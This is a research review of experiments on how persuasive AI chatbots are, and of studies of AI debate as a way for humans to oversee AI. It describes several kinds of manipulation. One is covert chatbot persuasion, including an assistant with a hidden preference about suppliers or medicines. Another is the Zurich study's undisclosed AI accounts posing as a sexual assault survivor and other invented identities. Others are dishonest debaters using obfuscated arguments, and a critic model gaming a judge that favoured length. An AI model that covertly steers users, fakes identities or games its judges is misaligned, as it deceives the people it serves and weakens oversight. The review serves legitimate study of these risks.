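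The explanation for the small effect depends on how often the topic came up. If it came up for one participant in ten, and the chatbot's arguments moved those people as much as an open conversation would have, the average effect over the whole group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the topic came up for nearly everyone, the arguments themselves must have been weak. That is also plausible, because a remark inside an answer to another question leaves little room for the many factual claims that go with larger shifts in other experiments.

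Hiding the chatbot's aim is unlikely to explain the gap. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people knew it was meant to persuade them, so hiding the aim should have made it more persuasive. Timing may explain a little of the gap, because the open conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade.

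Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's study is the best available evidence for a policy that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, since it combines random assignment with weeks of fairly natural use. It offers less reassurance about a chatbot designed to raise the topic itself, or to return to it whenever a user mentioned prices or wages, though users might notice and leave.

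The experiment also left several kinds of influence untested. It measured opinions on an economic policy, but people may ask chatbots about their health or money far more often, and with less settled views. All three groups used a chatbot, so the comparison would not show any political leaning that the ordinary one already had. A true effect of 1 percentage point could also give a company with 100 million users a million supporters. That would be a large gain by the standards of political advertising, but only the company, or someone who had secretly altered its model, could achieve it.

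### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies, without telling anyone, on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI had used in its rankings. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports how often the original poster awarded a reply a delta, the forum's mark for a changed mind.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on replies that had earned deltas. In each case the system wrote 16 drafts, a model compared them in a knockout tournament, and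 the winner was posted after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalised AI replies also had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts, who had already earned at least 30 deltas and had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. According to the draft, no user voiced suspicion that the accounts were posting AI-written comments.

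The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025 and called it unauthorised. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the draft, a researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, so these false identities passed the review.

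Reddit banned the accounts, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers replied that a university ethics committee had approved their work and that the research could help online communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by the approval but that the principal investigator had received a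 warning.

Unlike the participants whom Google DeepMind deceived, ChangeMyView's users had not agreed to take part in research. Some of them weighed invented testimony about rape or race as if it came from a real person. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university's ethics committee planned stricter reviews, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

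The figures that remain come from a short draft written while the experiment was still running. The comparison between kinds of AI reply is the most reliable part, because the researchers assigned these randomly. It provides no evidence that personal data helped much, which is consistent with the *Levers* experiments.

The comparison with people is weaker. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, whereas each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers also replied to 1,061 posts but dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. If none of the dropped posts would have produced a delta, the success rates would fall to about 8% for the personalised and generic replies and 4% for the third kind. Both rates would still exceed the human rate, so the missing posts alone probably don't explain the AI replies' higher success rate.

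A delta can also mark a small concession. The forum's users award one when a reply makes them reconsider or modify part of their view, so an 18% success rate doesn't mean that 18% of them switched sides. The experiment took place outside the laboratory, but these users had asked strangers to argue with them and so were already willing to listen.

The comments are public because Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive after the experiment was exposed. A later analysis, *How Far Did They Go?*, examines how the accounts used invented identities and signalled authority. This kind of analysis can measure how often the comments used these tactics, but not how much the tactics contributed to persuasion.

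### Records of ordinary use

AI companies have records of far more real conversations than any experiment could produce. Anthropic searched roughly 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of undue influence. The users in these conversations were discussing their own problems and had no reason to try to please a researcher.

Records of everyday chatbot conversations can show how often people ask what to believe or do, on which subjects, and how the chatbot replies. They can also reveal rare events. Something that happens once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 150 times in a sample of 1.5 million, but probably not at all in an experiment with 1,000 people.

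Researchers can't tell from chat transcripts what a user would have thought without the conversation. Suppose someone asks Claude whether to leave her job, Claude encourages her to, and she writes back that she has resigned. She may have made up her mind before asking. People who rely heavily on a chatbot may also differ from other users in ways that affect both their questions and their decisions, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the chatbot's influence. Many effects never appear in the transcript because they happen after the user leaves the conversation.

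Researchers can combine usage records, which show what share of people receive a given kind of advice, with experiments that measure its effect on them. For Kalla's covert chatbot, counting how often users of ordinary chatbots discuss economic policy would help show whether the result applies beyond the study. A company could measure exposure and effect together by randomly giving consenting users slightly different versions of a model and surveying them later.

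OpenAI's reports on covert propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT are another observational source. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that none of the five campaigns in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Several used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the reports include only campaigns that OpenAI discovered, and a skilful one might be harder to find.

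### Whether experiments overstate or understate influence

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

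The election result is weak evidence because many things move voters late in a campaign, and the failure of an AI-generated advertisement is little evidence about conversation. The texting figures are more relevant, but they don't conflict with the experiments. If the 1.7% who replied had all shifted by the 5 points that Chen and colleagues assumed, the average shift among the targeted voters would be 0.085 points, far too small to detect in an election. Tadepalli's evidence is therefore mostly about how few people listen, and it leaves open how much the listeners change their minds.

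Tadepalli also gives reasons to doubt the second step. People who volunteer for a study may hold their views loosely, and they tend to treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them, and changing a view they already hold harder still. In conversation experiments, though, models have often moved people who began on the opposite side, and in Kalla's open conversation the model argued against participants' existing views. Having a settled view doesn't seem to make people much harder to persuade once they have agreed to a long conversation.

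Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects outside experiments than to the experiments themselves. This judgement covers a very broad set of abilities, including building relationships, capturing attention and founding ideologies, so a model could be better than professional canvassers in a 14-minute chat and still fall in that range.

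Linch also presents the case that experiments understate how persuasive models can be. Researchers can't ethically exploit vulnerable people or lie about matters that could hurt them, as a determined manipulator would, and Linch considers the Zurich experiment more realistic because it was unfair. Experiments may also fail to draw out a model's full ability, since most use a few prompts and send the first reply, while the Zurich team chose the best of 16 replies.

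Evidence is mixed on whether lying makes language models more persuasive. Being allowed to invent evidence helped GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories, but fabrication gave no measurable advantage on British policy questions. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025, half of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no difference to how persuasive they were (0.00 scale points, with a standard error of 0.033). Ethical limits probably matter most where the honest case is weak or the argument depends on a personal story.

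The use of older models is a better-supported reason to think that some experiments understate influence. The 2025 paper found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, while Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper found newer models clearly more persuasive than advertisements. Part of the change may come from the instructions. The earlier prompts asked for simple language, listening and rapport, and the typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words, compared with more than 600 in the later experiments. Whatever the cause, if a chatbot's lasting effect rose by half, the earlier estimate of the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, from $74 to about $49 for unpaid participants who came through Meta.

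These corrections matter much less than the share of people who listen at all. Doubling the effect on each listener doubles the effect on a population, but raising the share who listen from 1% to 50% multiplies it by 50. The experiments therefore probably overstate what a campaign can achieve with strangers, even if they understate what the best current model can do with a willing listener.

The same reasoning suggests that models have more influence when people bring decisions to them. The 72-point effect in Anthropic's trial with Claude Code was on choices that came up during participants' work. An assistant with a hidden preference about suppliers, medicines or investments could act on it whenever users asked for help with those choices, even if they never discussed politics.

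## Why the skills for testing debate judges went into measuring persuasion

A debate judge has to notice when a fluent adviser is wrong, much like someone whose AI assistant secretly favours one supplier. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out how well people do this. Since then, the largest experiments have measured persuasion instead, so it can look as though AI companies recruited the right social scientists but gave them different work. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* involved 42,357 people, while Carro and colleagues' 2026 study of debate judges had 507.

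Testing debate judges and measuring persuasion require similar skills, but the published record only partly supports the idea that the skills carried over from one to the other. Most of the researchers who tested debate judges in 2019 went on to other work, and most of the people who measured persuasion came from elsewhere.

### How alike the experiments are

OpenAI's first plan for testing judges resembled the Anthropic team's work in 2024. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team in the second half of 2019. The team intended to show written debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site, and compare their accuracy as judges with two baselines. The easier baseline to beat was the judges' accuracy before they saw any argument, and the harder one was their accuracy after they read a single explanation, which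 might defend the correct answer or the incorrect one.

That harder baseline is itself a persuasion experiment, with one static message and a known answer. The table compares OpenAI's early designs with Anthropic's study.

| Part of the experiment | Judging a debate (OpenAI, 2019) | Persuasion (Anthropic, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two people, one honest and one lying | One person or model |
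| What the arguer tries to do | Win the judge's verdict | Move the reader's rating; the best human writer earns a bonus |
| Assignment | One debater gets the right answer, the other a wrong one | Writers get a claim at random |
| Before and after | Confidence in each side's claim | Support for the claim, from 1 to 7 |
| Outcome | Share of judges who pick the correct answer | Average movement towards the claim |

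Someone who can recruit participants, assign them at random and analyse their ratings could work on either debate judging or persuasion, but the two kinds of study need different questions. Anthropic needed topics on which people had no firm opinion. The OpenAI team needed questions that confused clever judges, that its debaters understood well, and that had one right answer but no conclusive argument for it.

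The team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. A question about slinkies failed because videos showed what the toy does but the debaters could not find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous when somebody tried to write the dishonest argument and found it fairly reasonable.

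### How OpenAI's plan changed

The OpenAI team gave up on the crowd experiment within months because it worried that Mechanical Turk workers would hurry through the task, a concern unrelated to persuasion. It switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most convincing part of the case.

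Instead of making a statistical comparison, Barnes and colleagues therefore set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. The team would run a few debates, look for the trick that had let the liar win, change the rules and try again. This was much faster than collecting enough judgements to compare averages.

One such trick was to use an ambiguous term. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't necessarily raise the total displacement. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The liar could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit the objection, and with only 250 characters for an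 argument, the honest debater often couldn't explain the switch.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the answer will be used, so a dishonest debater has to commit to one meaning or risk visibly contradicting themselves. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes, such as going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer seemed to have changed.

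They could not solve the next problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving recalled debaters who won with long, complicated arguments containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw, and the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving said there was still no good solution to this.

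By the end of 2019, the work was more like designing the rules of a game than running a survey. A social scientist skilled in sampling and preregistration would have had less to do than the original paper suggested. That is an inference, but the change of method is documented. It came more than four years before Anthropic's persuasion study.

### Where the researchers went

Irving continued to work on oversight. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists his posts as leader of OpenAI's Reflection Team, leader of DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team and chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. When he joined the institute, he argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and under-resourced. By mid-2026 he had co-founded Resolution, which works on the alignment of AI systems more capable than people.

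Askell moved to Anthropic and worked on training models, including the 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model's own feedback replaces some human ratings. She and Esin Durmus, who led the persuasion study a year later, also co-wrote a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is related to both debate and persuasion because it concerns how human approval can mislead training. Askell did not co-write the persuasion study.

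Neither are Irving, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang, the four main researchers on OpenAI's human debates. Barnes, whom Filan (2021) interviewed about how people behaved in those debates, later founded METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own. Ouyang became first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. If OpenAI reused its experience of human judgement anywhere, it was probably in collecting the ratings that train chatbots.

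The people who measured persuasion had usually learned how to do it elsewhere. Durmus was already studying persuasion at Cornell in 2018, when she and Claire Cardie published a paper on how readers' prior beliefs affect which side of an online debate persuades them. Stuart Ritchie, her co-author on Anthropic's 2024 post, was a psychologist who had written a book about unreliable research. The post ended by inviting readers to apply to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team.

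Two links run from the 2019 paper to later persuasion research. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* thanks a Josh Kalla for feedback, very probably the political scientist who later ran the eight-week chatbot experiment. If so, he was a persuasion researcher who advised on debate and then returned to persuasion, since he had published field experiments on canvassing since 2016. Irving and Askell also talked to Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments were their model. Philipp Schoenegger, who later wrote a forecasting paper with Tetlock, was a lead author of the quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid people argued for right and wrong answers. This is the closest example of persuasion research drawing the kind of talent Irving and Askell were looking for.

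Some researchers have kept working on both subjects. At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton, Sophie Bridgers and Michael Henry Tessler all helped write the 2024 paper that supplied the company's definition of manipulation. Kenton has also led two studies of debate, the later of which is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Bridgers has studied how AI assistance affects human raters. Tessler is better known for separate work on a model that drafts statements a divided group can accept. Rohin Shah co-authored both the 2026 debate paper and the 2024 tests with the suspicious link and the charity donations.

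At Anthropic, Alex Tamkin co-wrote the persuasion study and is thanked, along with Askell and Irving, in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. At the UK AI Security Institute, Christopher Summerfield co-wrote the *Levers* paper and then, with Irving, a paper calling for more research on human supervisors. These connections fit neighbouring teams sharing some staff better than they fit people leaving judge experiments for persuasion. However, author lists can't show why anyone chose a subject, and an acknowledgement may reflect only a single conversation.

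### The judge experiments that continued

In an early test with human judges in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University used questions about long texts and found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university tried again in 2023 with stronger debaters. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of the university's debate team.

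The debaters in the 2023 experiment had read the story, while the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Michael's team compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser's answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and their confidence matched their accuracy better after debates. But when GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

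Models soon improved enough to replace the student debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. This gap is larger than the one in the 2023 experiment partly because the unaided judges had no adviser to quote the story to them. In this setting, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

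In both experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Later studies removed that advantage and used topics on which people already had beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

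Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, and arranged for roughly half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. They found that debate raised accuracy and a single adviser did not, but this result should be read with some caution. The debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would also have improved. The group finished at 57.6%, which is 7.6 points above guessing. This is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points for the 92 judges that the percentages imply. The final 9-point gap between debate and the single adviser is also within the margin of error.

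In the same study, Carro and colleagues tested some of the 2019 questions about teamwork. When they combined the judges' verdicts into group votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). A simple weighted vote on separate verdicts therefore did at least as well as a moderated discussion.

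At Google DeepMind, Bridgers and others studied raters who checked facts in a model's answers with help from an AI assistant. Showing raters the evidence the assistant had found helped them decide when to trust it, while showing them its verdict and explanation led them to rely on it too much. The experiment scored human supervisors' judgments against the correct answers, as Irving and Askell had wanted, though it had no opposing debater.

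The UK AI Security Institute has tried to get researchers elsewhere to do more of this work. Its *Cognitive Science*, a funding agenda that Irving posted in August 2025, draws many of its questions from the 2019 paper. These include whether raters should have more time, whether discussion helps them, and whether people tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it without question. The agenda also calls for experiments in which people play the debaters, and notes that recent human debates have not tried cross-examination. It recommends the two New York experiments and the one on COVID-19 claims as earlier research with human judges.

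Nine months later, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving and Summerfield, wrote in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that the cognitive and social properties of human judgement "remain strikingly under-examined" in alignment. They had an interest in saying so because they were seeking researchers for the field, but the small number of studies supports their claim.

### Why persuasion experiments multiplied

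Companies had a use for persuasion measurements. OpenAI's 2023 framework required a persuasion grade before release, while no comparable rule required anyone to measure how well people judge a debate. If such rules influence research, the research should change when the rules do, and to some extent it did. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in 2025 and then ran its nine studies. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category the same year, although its human tests had already shrunk by then. This contrast is the best available evidence that demand influenced the research, but it covers only two companies, and OpenAI had also become dissatisfied with its tests.

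Anthropic's motives were less tied to rules. It was concerned about misuse, including in elections, and it described persuasion as a proxy for how well models match human skill in an important domain. Debate, by contrast, could become useful to a company only later, if it improved training.

Persuasion research probably got going first because models could write persuasive messages before they could debate well. GPT-3 could already write a message that changed readers' views about as much as a human-written one, while GPT-4 was still a poor debater in 2023. Writing one argument is easier than answering an opponent's. Irving said in 2026 that models' accuracy still decayed after a few turns of adversarial reasoning. But Khan's team had useful AI debaters by early 2024, before most of the large persuasion experiments began, so the models' abilities cannot fully explain why the gap persisted.

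The difficulty of finding suitable questions may also have put some researchers off. Irving and Askell listed nine properties they wanted in a debate task and admitted that several conflicted. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements and acknowledged that no subject experts had checked them. No source cited here gives this difficulty as a reason for choosing persuasion over debate, so its influence is a guess. The quiz experiment also shows that a persuasion study can use questions with known answers without much trouble if ordinary trivia is suitable.

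The more important difference may be that debate researchers could replace the human judge. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a small Gemini model gave eight verdicts on every answer to a mathematics problem, and the larger model learned from the average. Paying people to give that many verdicts at every step of training would cost too much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also starts from the problem that human labels are expensive, but adds that machine labels can be brittle.

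Persuasion researchers have had less freedom to replace human judges with models, because they want to know the effect on people and Anthropic's attempt to use models as raters had failed. In a training method, by contrast, developers may reasonably swap the judge for a cheaper one if the method still works. Kenton and colleagues' result held up. The model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic arguing against each solution, compared with 72.6% with a single player and no critic. With perfect grading, it would have reached 77.3%.

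It is still doubtful that model judges can stand in for human ones. The debates that helped Carro and colleagues' human judges lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. The models already knew more about the topics than the human judges did, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

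The way companies divided the work probably also played a part. Anthropic gave persuasion to a team that studied society, and debate to alignment researchers, most of whom work on machine learning. But there is little evidence that this division was a cause, and the overlapping author lists at Google DeepMind are evidence against a strict division. Demand for persuasion figures and the replacement of human judges are better supported explanations, because the companies' actions show signs of both.

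### Judge accuracy calculated from a persuasion experiment

Researchers can use some of the persuasion data to study judges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment that is in effect a test of consultancy. By the earlier calculation, an even mix of honest and deceptive advice lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left it unchanged when it came from human persuaders.

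For DeepSeek v3, in the follow-up, honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points (a) and deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5 (b), so the change, (a − b)/2, was

(8.3 − 17.5)/2 = −4.6 points

Part of each of these losses arises because most answers were already right, which left more answers for deceptive advice to make wrong than for honest advice to correct. The losses therefore make people look worse at telling honest advice from deceptive advice than they are.

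To see how much this matters, imagine quiz takers who adopt the adviser's answer on a fixed share f of the questions, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise answer as they would alone. Let p be their accuracy alone, now written as a fraction. Then honest advice adds f(1 − p), deceptive advice takes away fp, and an even mixture changes accuracy by

½[f(1 − p) − fp] = f(1 − 2p)/2

This is negative whenever p is above one half. For these imaginary people, a + b = f, so adding the two measured effects gives f. For Claude, f is 0.122 + 0.151 = 0.273 and p is 0.702, so blind followers would have lost 5.5 points.

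| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Measured change (points) | Change for blind followers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Paid person | 70.2% | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | −4.6 | −6.5 |

Real quiz takers did better than blind followers by about 4 points with Claude, 3 with human advisers and 2 with DeepSeek. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, assuming a person's scores on honest and deceptive advice vary independently. So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, at least with Claude. This limited the harm from bad advice, but not by enough to make an unreliable adviser worth having.

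A discrepancy in the data could change the sign of the result. Each question had two options, so when the adviser was right, the share of quiz takers who followed the advice should equal the share who answered correctly. For Claude, Liu and colleagues report that 88.6% followed the advice but 82.4% answered correctly. If 88.6% were correct, *a* would be 18.4 instead of 12.2, and the even mixture would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points. The change in accuracy would be small either way, and the experiments on COVID-19 claims and on little-known science also found small changes with a single adviser.

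The quiz takers were imperfect stand-ins for supervisors of advanced AI because they already knew many of the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' British participants, who could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, may be closer to a supervisor who lacks the knowledge to judge an AI's claims. But questions such as whether to keep the monarchy have no correct answer, so a and b cannot be calculated from that study's data.

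### What an opponent changes

All these persuasion experiments give the participant a harder task than a debate does, because nobody in the conversation is trying to help her find the persuader's mistakes, so any false claim she misses goes unchallenged. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An honest opponent with access to the same story could have quoted that evidence.

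Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw in a false argument by herself. An opponent finds it 70% of the time, and once it has been pointed out, the judge accepts the point 80% of the time. Her chance of rejecting the argument is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62% instead of 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who is easy to mislead in a persuasion experiment might still be a good debate judge. They also show what obfuscated arguments do. If the opponent can never find the flaw, the judge is back at 20%, or lower if she takes the opponent's silence as a sign that there is none.

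An opponent can also make the judging worse. In early runs of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words on the critic's replies stopped this, though some clarity was lost. This result and Hackenburg and colleagues' test of models at human speed are both reasons to control length when testing a judge.

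Debate also doesn't help every judge who starts out wrong. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs about some topics before judging. Its accuracy on those topics fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, but rose from 11% to 21% after it questioned a single adviser. Reading two opposing cases may have let the model side with the one it already agreed with. People also do this, as Irving and Askell had feared.

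A persuasion experiment could test for this directly by adding a second model as an opponent. The opponent could check every claim the persuader made, which participants have no time to do, and dispute only the ones it thought false. If the experiment used factual questions instead of policies, researchers could measure both attitude shift and judge accuracy in the same participants, with and without the opponent.
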